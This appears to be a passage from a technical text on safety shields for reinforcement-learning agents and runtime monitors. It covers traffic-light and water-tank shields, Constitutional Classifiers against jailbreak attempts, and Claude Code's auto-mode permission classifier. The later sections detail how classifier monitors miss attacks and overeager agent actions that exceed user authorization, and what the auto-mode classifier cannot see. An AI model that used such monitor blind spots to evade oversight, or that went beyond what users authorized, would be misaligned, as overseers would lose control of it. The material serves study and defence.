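Training the ACAS Xu networks saved storage, and splitting them up kept them fast. Training still required a model of two aircraft, because the networks learned from a table computed from such a model. People also still had to write a specification. Neither the table nor the networks were derived from a requirement that aircraft never collide when they can avoid it, and researchers found avoidable collisions in both as soon as they wrote such a requirement and checked it.

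Single decisions were easier to check in the table, because each entry can be compared with a formula. Verifiers have since made them almost as easy to check in networks this small. Checking whole flights requires a model of how the aircraft move, assumptions about the intruder, and a proof that covers every later step, whether the controller is a table or a network. An engineer who has all three can train the controller and still get a guarantee as strong as synthesis would give, as long as the verifier finishes and its answer is correct.

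Without a model, a developer cannot compute a table or prove a certificate, and can only train and test. Where a model exists but no controller can always satisfy the specification, as in collision avoidance, someone has to decide which risks to accept. The ACAS X designers did this by setting the penalties in the optimization. The safe regions offer a better approach, in which a proof rules out the avoidable collisions in straight flight and the optimization handles the encounters that no proof covers.

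## Shields that correct a learning agent's actions

A trained controller may be too large to verify, or may still be learning while in use. Engineers can leave such a controller unverified and put a small verified component between it and the machine. The safe regions for ACAS X could have been used this way, to replace unsafe advice in flight. Researchers call such a component a shield when it is synthesized. A shield blocks or replaces actions that could lead to violating a safety specification, and lets all other actions through.

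### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), is a predecessor of shields. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation summarizes it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. A Simplex system has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, and a simple baseline controller that is certified as safe. A certified decision module watches the system and switches to the baseline controller when danger is imminent. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler, well-understood secondary controller can stabilize.

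The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second and the baseline controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The drone needs 10 metres to stop. If the module checks the distance ten times a second, the drone covers another metre between checks, so the module must switch as soon as it measures less than 11 metres.

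Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that once the baseline controller takes over in traditional Simplex, it stays in control forever. They found little earlier work on handing control back. A shield instead corrects single actions, so the advanced controller keeps control the rest of the time. The designer also doesn't have to write a baseline controller, because the synthesis algorithm computes which actions are safe.

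### Correcting a traffic light

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware too complex to model-check. One of its examples is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, but the shield enforces only three rules. The two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other.

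A circuit that always shows red to both roads satisfies all three rules. The researchers therefore also required minimum interference, which means that the shield changes the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible. To do this, the shield has to track what the correct output could have been. If the farm road has green and the controller then gives green to both roads, the correct output could have been green for the farm road only or red for both. The shield follows both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. The researchers also limited how many steps in a row the shield may deviate from the controller's output after an error. If the controller makes another error during that time, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its changes.

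The tool generated this shield in a fraction of a second, and the shield needs only five memory bits and 41 gates. The researchers attached it to a controller with two deliberate bugs. When the controller switched green directly from the farm road to the highway, the shield showed red to both roads for one step before letting the highway's light turn green. When the controller left the farm road's light green despite an emergency vehicle, the shield turned that light red.

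Following every possibility can take time exponential in the number of states in the rules' automata. For the AMBA arbiter, the tool built shields for six sets of guarantees in about four minutes or less each. It ran for over an hour without a result on three other sets, even though each contained only three or four guarantees.

### Computing a shield for a water tank

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn the most. It has to try an action to find out that it is bad, so a penalty for crashing cannot prevent the first crash. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues used a shield to enforce safety from the first step of training.

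One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and should learn to save energy, but nobody knows in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out at any time. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The algorithm has five steps:

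1. It translates the specification into a safety automaton. The automaton records the valve's setting and how long the valve must still keep it, and enters an error state when the agent breaks a rule.
2. It takes an abstract world model from the designer. The model contains the water level and every change that the flows allow, but no probabilities and nothing about energy.
3. It combines the automaton and the model into a game in which the environment chooses the flows and the agent sets the valve. This game has 602 states.
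4. It computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid errors forever. Starting from the error states, it keeps removing states from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, whatever the agent does.
5. For each state in the winning region, it lists the actions that keep the game in that region for every possible flow. These lists are the shield.

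Suppose the tank holds one litre and the valve must stay closed for another second. That litre may flow out, so the algorithm removes this state. It then removes the state with two litres and two seconds to wait, since a litre may flow out in the first second. If the agent closed the valve at three litres, the tank could be in this two-litre state a second later. The shield therefore forbids closing the valve at three litres, although the tank would not run dry until three seconds later.

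The same reasoning applies to a full tank. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, or up to 6 litres. The level can safely rise from 93 to 99, but from 94 the tank could overflow. In whole litres, the lists for a valve that is free to change are:

| Valve | Water level | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1–3 litres | Keep open |
| Open | 4–97 litres | Keep open or close |
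| Open | 98–99 litres | Close |
| Closed | 1 litre | Open |
| Closed | 2–93 litres | Keep closed or open |
| Closed | 94–99 litres | Keep closed |

Over most of this range the agent has a free choice, and there it can learn to save energy.

### Restricting choices or correcting them

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the allowed actions to choose from. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list. Several common algorithms have versions that do, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview by some of the method's inventors.

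A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This also works for a finished controller that nobody can change, and the agent doesn't need information about the shield.

However, a post-shield complicates training. Suppose the agent tries to close the valve at three litres, the shield keeps it open, and the agent receives a reward. If the training algorithm credits the reward to closing, the agent may keep trying to close the valve, which is harmless only while the shield is active. The developer can punish the attempt instead, but that doesn't guarantee the agent will stop. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

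They tested shields in four simulated settings. In a small grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Synthesizing the shield took two seconds, and the shielded robot broke no rules and learned faster. A car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's performance. In the water tank setting, agents learned the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

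These experiments show that a shield need not slow down learning, but they did little to test the shield's world model. The researchers had an exact model of the grid worlds. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would depend on sensors that can fail.

### Pac-Man and a limited risk

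In Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The ghosts can surround the player, so no shield can rule out capture. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues limited the risk instead. They observed ghosts in small mazes and counted how often each ghost moved in each direction, depending on where the player was. From these counts they built a Markov decision process, the kind of model used for ACAS X. For each move, a model checker computed the probability of capture within ten steps if the player makes the safest moves afterwards.

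The shield allows a move *a* if

*δ × p(a) ≤ p(safest move)*

where *p* is this probability and *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With *δ* = 0.5, the shield allows moves up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest move carries a 2% risk of capture, the shield allows a move with a 3% risk and blocks one with a 10% risk.

The researchers looked only ten steps ahead because, over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and because errors in the ghost model add up. To save computation, they left the dots out of the shield's model. Since each dot is either present or eaten, this reduced one maze from about 10^50 states to 10^12. The largest maze still took about six hours on a single processor core.

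| Maze | Ghosts | Training games won without shield | Training games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop three or four ghosts from encircling the player. The method did better in a simulated warehouse, where forklifts had to avoid each other. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

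This kind of shield does not bound the total risk, even if the model is perfect. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a limit of 10% on the total risk. At each step, the agent can take a safe action A or an action B that fails 10% of the time. A shield that counts only future risk allows B at every step, because the risk from that step on is 10% if the agent takes A afterwards. An agent that takes B every time fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

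A shield could prevent this by keeping a record of the risks already taken. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, no shield can both enforce such a bound and leave alone every agent that respects it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless button and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 50%. An agent that would press the fatal button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that would press it in both is certain to die. To keep the second agent within the limit, the shield has to block the fatal button in at least one room. Because it sees only the room the agent is in, it then also interferes with an agent that would press the fatal button only in that room, which was acceptable.

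Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted safely in the other room. It never interferes with an acceptable agent, but it may exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the opposite and keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it was as restrictive as a shield that allows only the safest actions. Their most practical proposal starts with the safest actions and adds decisions from a log one at a time. It keeps each one only if the worst agent the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In the example, it might permit the fatal button in the left room and from then on refuse it in the right one. The shield can still be extended between the agent's runs, but updating it during a run can break the guarantee. It may also need a very large log before it allows much.

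### Changing requirements and learned models

An ordinary shield enforces one fixed specification, but a robot in an unfamiliar building discovers new obstacles as it moves. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) divide the robot's surroundings into cells and compute one shield per cell in advance, as if that cell held the only obstacle. Their coarsest grid has 400 cells, so preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles would require 2^400 shields.

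At each step, the algorithm combines the shields for the obstacles in view by keeping only the actions they all allow. This can leave a state without any action, for example if one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The algorithm repeatedly removes such states until every remaining state has an allowed action. It also treats everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle. The robot therefore moves only to positions where the next shield can protect it.

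In simulation, the robot never hit an obstacle. Preparation took three to nineteen minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Each update took from a fraction of a second to several seconds, which was up to five times faster than computing a new shield. But the robot's model advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so on the test hardware, a real robot would often have to wait for its shield to update.

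Corsi and colleagues round positions and speeds to a grid. Könighofer and colleagues point to another approach, by Rodriguez and others (2024), that uses LTL modulo theories. This logic extends temporal logic to data other than true-or-false signals, so a designer can write a condition such as *level < 100* directly. With numeric values, the shield also has more actions to choose from when it replaces one. Corsi and colleagues pick the safe action closest to the one the agent chose, but they consider it an open problem which replacement is best in the long run.

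All of these shields need a world model, but Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the true dynamics are seldom known in practice. Their shield uses a range for each probability instead of a single number. If an operator logs 1,000 drone flights through a gap and the wind pushes the drone off course in 50 of them, the best estimate of that probability is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. The shield has to keep the risk acceptable for every value in the range. The guarantee is only as reliable as the range, which may not contain the true value.

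The guarantee becomes weaker the less the designer knows. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield with three modes. If the designer supplies the exact probabilities, the agent is safe from the start of training. If the shield estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical. In the third mode, the shield has no model and learns directly how dangerous each action is. The only guarantee is that these estimates converge, so accidents can still happen before that point.

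A program can sometimes write the model of a simulated environment. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model from a grid world with a single function call, and the user doesn't have to read it. This works because the grid world's code already contains its rules, whereas someone has to find out the rules of a real warehouse before modeling it.

The size of the model is another limit. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but expect that real applications may need far more. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses only the states the agent can reach soon, and does so while the agent is running. This avoids building the whole model and saves memory, but the analysis has to finish before the agent's next decision.

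### Wrong models, dead ends and excessive caution

Suppose a surge in the water supply raises the tank's inflow to 3 litres per second. An agent that opens the valve at 93 litres can then overfill the tank, even though the shield allowed the action. After that, the shield may stop protecting the tank altogether. The game in Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm enters a "paradise" state as soon as the environment does something the model excludes. The agent counts as having won there, so the shield allows every action, including closing the valve on a nearly empty tank. Specifications of the form *assumptions → guarantees* have the same weakness.

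Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to define a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available, for states outside the winning region. This fallback resembles the baseline controller of Simplex, but without a proof that it will succeed. A designer can also build a margin into the model. If the model allows an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the shield forbids opening the valve above 90 litres instead of 93, and the surge does no harm.

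Each margin restricts the agent's actions further, and too large a margin leaves no safe action. If the inflow could reach 33 litres per second, three seconds of it could overfill a tank containing only one litre, but leaving the valve closed could let the tank run dry, so no shield exists for that model. The designer then has to relax a requirement, for instance by letting the valve close again after one second and accepting more wear.

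Even when a shield exists, it can be too cautious. In an experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated drone delivered packages among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps sent the drone on a long detour. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With these shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or with none.

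Corsi and colleagues' robot sometimes got stuck, which a safety specification does not forbid. Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield when the agent stops making progress and then tightening it again, which accepts more risk. A shield can also block actions that would put the goal out of reach, such as flying until too little battery remains to get to the destination. The agent still has to find its way there, and Könighofer and colleagues note that it eventually will under certain assumptions, for example if it keeps trying random actions occasionally.

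### What the agent still has to learn

A shield blocks unsafe actions, but the agent still has to learn which safe actions work best. The water tank's shield allows both wasteful and economical valve settings, and the agent learns which ones save energy only through training. In Pac-Man, the shield's model left out the dots that the player must eat to win. A planner that included them would have had to handle about 10^50 states, while the learning agent used a few features, such as the distance to the nearest dot.

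Training can also supply part of the shield's world model, as it did for the ghosts' behaviour. On a real drone, a trained vision system would often supply the obstacles' positions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the drone out of every state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that the vision system has classified an object correctly. The developer therefore still has to trust the trained vision system, even though the shield removes the need to trust the trained controller.

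## Monitors generated from formulas and monitors trained on examples

Unlike a shield, a monitor needs no world model, because it only reports on events that have already happened. It can therefore watch a system whose inner workings nobody understands, such as a language model. The monitor checks a single run against a specification, either live or from a log, which computer scientists call runtime verification.

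If a rule concerns events that appear in a log, such as deletions, an algorithm can generate the monitor from a formula. AI companies also need monitors for harmful text, which they train on examples.

### From a formula to an automaton

Suppose each confirmation now covers only one deletion, so the agent may delete a file only if the user has confirmed since the last deletion. The formula has two parts:

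*(not delete) unless confirm*

*always (delete → next ((not delete) unless confirm))*

Here "A unless B" means that A holds at every step before the first B, and forever if B never occurs. The first line covers the first deletion, and the second line covers all later ones.

If the log has one event per step, a three-state automaton can monitor this rule. It starts in "locked". A confirmation moves it to "unlocked", and a deletion then moves it back to "locked". A deletion in "locked" moves it to "violated", which it never leaves. Other events don't change its state.

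| Step | Event in the log | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List files | Locked | Undecided |
| 2 | Confirm | Unlocked | Undecided |
| 3 | Delete | Locked | Undecided |
| 4 | Delete | Violated | False |
| 5 | Confirm | Violated | False |

The three possible verdicts come from *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. The verdict is "false" if no continuation of the run can satisfy the formula, "true" if every continuation satisfies it, and "undecided" otherwise. The deletion monitor never reports "true", because the agent could always delete something without confirmation later. Other rules can be permanently satisfied. For example, a program may have to finish its initialization before it starts any parallel threads. Once the initialization is complete, nothing can break this rule, so the monitor reports "true" and can stop.

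To generate a monitor, the algorithm builds one automaton for the formula and another for its negation. In each, it marks the states from which the automaton could still accept some infinite run. If the log leaves the formula's automaton without a marked state, the verdict is "false". If this happens to the negation's automaton, the verdict is "true". The algorithm then makes both automata deterministic, combines them, and merges states to get the smallest possible machine. This machine reaches each verdict at the earliest step the log allows.

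Like synthesis, generating a monitor from a formula can produce a doubly exponential number of states, but there is no game to solve and no specification is unrealizable. Bauer and colleagues tried 97 formulas from a survey of specifications used in practice and got a useful monitor for 54 of them. The number of states in each monitor was roughly comparable to the length of its formula.

Another technique rewrites the formula after each event into one that the rest of the run must satisfy, without using an automaton. For the deletion rule, the formula stays the same after a confirmed deletion and becomes "false" after an unconfirmed one. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor proved this technique correct with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024).

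### What a monitor cannot decide or enforce

For the other 43 formulas, the algorithm produced a monitor with one state, which always reports "undecided". This happens with *always eventually backup*, which requires backups to keep happening forever, because any finite log could continue with endless backups or with none. The liveness rule for deletions has the same problem. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) describes a refinement that splits "undecided" into "currently true" and "currently false". Such a monitor could at least show that a confirmed deletion is still outstanding.

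Some monitors can also halt the system they watch. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a mechanism that only watches and halts can enforce only safety properties. The mechanism observes a single run, so the policy has to be a condition on single runs. It has no information about future steps, so it can't let a violation pass because a later step might repair it. And it has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

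The first condition rules out policies about information flow. A message leaks a secret if a different secret would have led to a different message, so detecting a leak requires comparing the current run with other possible runs. Engineers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as one of Schneider's examples, which forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file. An automaton with two states can enforce this rule, but it would also stop an AI agent from sending a harmless email after looking at a calendar.

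Some safety properties can't be enforced either. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, much as the Dutch lock engineers distinguish controllable from uncontrollable events. For example, a mechanism that can only halt the agent can't enforce the ten-second deadline for deletions, because halting the agent doesn't delete the file or stop time from passing.

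*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies more powerful monitors called edit automata, which can suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. Suppose every run that changes files must eventually write an audit entry. If the agent can always still write the entry, this is a liveness property, so halting can't enforce it. An edit automaton can hold the changes back until the entry appears and then release everything in order. If the entry never appears, no change takes effect and the rule still holds.

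This only works if the run keeps reaching points at which everything so far is in order. Take the rule that every open file must eventually be closed. An agent opens files A and B, closes and reopens A, closes and reopens B, and repeats this forever. It obeys the rule, but once both files are open, they are never both closed again, so the automaton would hold back the agent's actions forever. The automaton also can't hold back an action whose real result the agent needs. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, the monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have been sent.

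### A generated monitor for unmanned aircraft

Aircraft monitors must process numerical data as well as events. Researchers at Saarland University and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used the specification language RTLola to generate monitors for superARTIS, an unmanned helicopter. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes three specifications. The first checks that the helicopter stays inside a twelve-sided permitted area. At each new position, the monitor computes whether the line from the previous position crosses a side. The second looks for implausible or missing sensor readings. For instance, it raises a warning if the GPS receiver reports fewer than nine satellites more than twelve times in five seconds. The third compares the GPS readings with those of the accelerometer.

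A compiler turned each specification into a circuit for an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. The monitor therefore doesn't take computing time from the flight controller, and the engineers know its memory and power needs before take-off. Each circuit used less than 600 bytes of memory and at most 2.1 watts, about as much power as some Raspberry Pi hobby computers draw when idle. But each took up about half of the chip's logic or more, so running all three together would probably require a larger chip.

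The researchers tested the monitors by replaying recorded data at its original speed. In the log of a reconnaissance flight, the monitor detected all twelve crossings of the boundary. The other log came from an enclosed backyard, where people had pushed an aircraft around by hand while the walls reflected the GPS signals. Here the monitors reported 113 violations by the GPS receiver, many with the same cause, and 36 disagreements between the GPS and the accelerometer. The researchers had not yet done the flight test.

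RTLola monitors later flew on a cargo drone made by the German company Volocopter. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that monitors in the ground station tracked the phases of the flight and warned the remote pilot when the drone came close to its boundary. Another specification required a control computer that lost its main connection to switch to the backup within 200 milliseconds. Some of the monitors were never test-flown, and the paper doesn't report that any monitor caught a violation during flight. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) names the DLR and Volocopter projects as RTLola's major case studies.

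At Volocopter, the specifications stayed the same throughout development, but the monitor needed new code to connect it to the aircraft's data at every stage, from log files to simulators to radio links. An error in this code, such as two swapped columns, would make a correct monitor give wrong verdicts.

The verdicts also depend on the sensors' accuracy. In the backyard, the GPS speed was off by up to 1.5 metres per second. If the estimated position is five metres off, the helicopter can be outside the boundary while the monitor correctly reports that the estimate is inside. Drawing the boundary five metres further in helps, as a margin does with shields.

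### Classifiers trained from a written constitution

Anthropic uses trained language models called Constitutional Classifiers to screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language description of what is allowed and what isn't. They then generate artificial conversations from it and train the classifiers on those. In the first version, one classifier read the user's input and another read Claude's output.

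*Exstill* (2026) reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the original paper, estimated the computation by counting the tokens each classifier would have to process in 1,000 real exchanges. Human testers had spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier prototype, to which these figures don't apply. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method (2025), the prototype resisted the attacks but refused too many harmless requests. The later version did about as well as the prototype on artificial attacks.

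A successor appeared in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation by screening all traffic with a linear probe. At each token, the probe calculates a score

*z = w · a + b*

where *a* is a list of numbers that Claude has already computed inside its network, and *w* and *b* come from training. For one open model, the researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token for such a probe, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the score is high, a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.

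The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an answer while Claude is still writing it. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared paragraph. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens at which the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens to prevent a single odd word from triggering a refusal. RTLola's satellite warning similarly ignores a single bad reading.

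The probe, used alone, missed about 1.4% of some 7,000 recorded attacks when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection. The researchers also paid people to attack each complete system. They recorded a serious weakness when a single method of attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computation (previous system = 100%) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
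|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and easy to measure. *Exstill* reports Anthropic's estimate that the new system adds only about 1% to the computation for one of its Claude models. The refusal rate is also low. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries without blocking them. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in the original paper, but their own version of the previous system refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests.

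The evidence on robustness is weaker. The last row is based on one weakness found in about 198,000 attempts, and the second row on two in 226,000, so chance could explain the difference. People outside the paid programme also broke the system in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Tests like these show how hard it is to find a weakness, whereas the deletion monitor is proven to report every unconfirmed deletion in its log.

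### Why nobody has a formula for "harmful"

The constitution is a kind of specification, but no program can check a classifier against it, because it is written in ordinary language. Translating it into logic would require a definition of "harmful", which is a vague word. As a harmless general remark about a poison is expanded into a complete recipe, there is no obvious point at which it becomes harmful. Cunningham and colleagues had to choose such a point to score their tests. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer, though a third would also have been a reasonable threshold. Language models wrote the criteria and graded the answers.

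The same words can also be harmful in one conversation and harmless in another. A list of symptoms may help a doctor recognize a poisoning or help a poisoner choose a substance. This is why the newer classifiers take both the question and the answer as input. A formula can refer to earlier events too, but somebody has to name the relevant ones in advance, and a conversation can supply context in too many ways to list.

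Finally, harm depends on facts about the world. Chemical instructions may be dangerous or harmless depending on whether the chemistry works, so a specification would have to contain that chemistry. A formula that bans a list of words would be easier to write, and an algorithm could turn it into a provably correct monitor within seconds. But that monitor would block a student's homework for containing a banned word and allow dangerous advice that contained none.

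A trained classifier can draw on what a language model has learned about chemistry and people's intentions. Training is currently the only method that works for this job, although the resulting classifier makes errors.

### Formulas over learned predicates

A developer can combine the two methods by letting a classifier decide whether a basic statement is true and a formula decide what follows from it. Suppose an agent that has read a confidential document may not send anything outside the company until the user approves:

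*always (confidential → next ((not send) unless approve))*

The log records when the agent sends something and when the user approves. A classifier labels each document as confidential or not. The automaton is as small as the one for deletions, and it provably reports every forbidden message that follows a document the classifier has flagged.

Assume that the classifier misses 1% of confidential documents. In 100 runs, the agent reads one confidential document and then sends a message without approval. If the errors are independent, the probability that the monitor misses at least one of these violations is

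*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

To reduce it to 1%, the developer needs a classifier that misses only about 0.01%. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 confidential test documents with no misses. The errors also may not be independent. If all 100 documents are of a type that the classifier doesn't recognize, the monitor misses all 100 violations. Improving the formula or the automaton would not reduce the classifier's errors.

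False alarms also add up. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary documents and the agent reads 500 of them in a day, the chance of at least one false flag is *1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰*, or about 39%. Because the automaton stores the flag, the next harmless message counts as a violation unless the user has given approval in the meantime.

A second classifier can catch documents that the first one misses. If each independently misses 1% of confidential documents and the monitor flags a document when either classifier does, only 0.01% get past both, while the rate of false flags roughly doubles. Independent errors are hard to get from classifiers trained on the same data. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely on recorded attacks than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining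 the two classifiers.

A monitor could also report an inconclusive result. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for runs in which the visible events leave a formula undefined. A developer could similarly treat middling classifier scores as inconclusive and pass those cases to a person. This would catch only errors with middling scores, and the classifier may make others with high confidence.

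Even so, combining the automaton with a classifier is better than asking a trained model to judge the whole log. That model could misjudge the document or lose track of it a thousand steps later, as Yue's agent lost her instruction. The automaton can't lose track of the document, so the developer can concentrate the testing on the classifier. The developer doesn't need a classifier if owners mark documents as confidential when storing them, because the monitor can check for the mark. The remaining risk is that owners forget. Harmful text still needs a classifier, because the model writes it on the spot and nobody can mark it beforehand.

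## Permission gates for language-model agents

A permission gate checks an agent's actions, which are easier to recognize than harmful text. An agent acts through tool calls, each with a name and arguments, so a program can often recognize a file deletion without understanding the conversation. Determining whether the user wanted that file deleted is harder. The coding agent Claude Code has a gate that uses a language model to make this judgement. Other gates apply explicit rules, some of which come with proofs.

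### A language model that approves commands

Claude Code originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and stopped reading them closely because they had to click so often. In auto mode, a language model answers the requests instead.

Most calls never reach the classifier. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as blanket permission to run Python. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

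The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model with its instructions in a prompt. The prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletions, disabled logging and changes pushed straight to a project's main branch. It also lists exceptions and trusted places, which by default include only the current code repository. The model must treat anything the agent decided on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

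The classifier first gives a quick yes or no on each call and is prompted to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it reviews the same call again, reasoning before it decides. It sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't influence the decision. It also doesn't see the results of earlier calls, because those may contain text from strangers. Without those results, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked that number up or invented it.

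Anthropic measured both kinds of error. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized.

| Test set | Error | Quick answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

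Letting the classifier reason removes most false alarms but also lets a larger number of dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but then mistook something the user said for consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

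The 17% figure is rough because it corresponds to only about nine of 52 actions, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The test set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. The classifier may do better or worse on dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

### How auto mode compares with people

In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once per session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands,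 or 89%.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed the other 110. Testers also grew less careful, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers' own files weren't at risk, and they might have been more careful on their own machines. But real users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that many of them don't read closely either. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easier to classify than the overeager actions, which are difficult because the classifier has to work out what the user agreed to.

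A gate that provably enforces the explicit rule *always (delete → confirmed)* still lets through any command the user confirms. If such a gate had guarded the testers' sessions in the experiment, with their approval as the confirmation, it would have allowed 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands without violating its specification.

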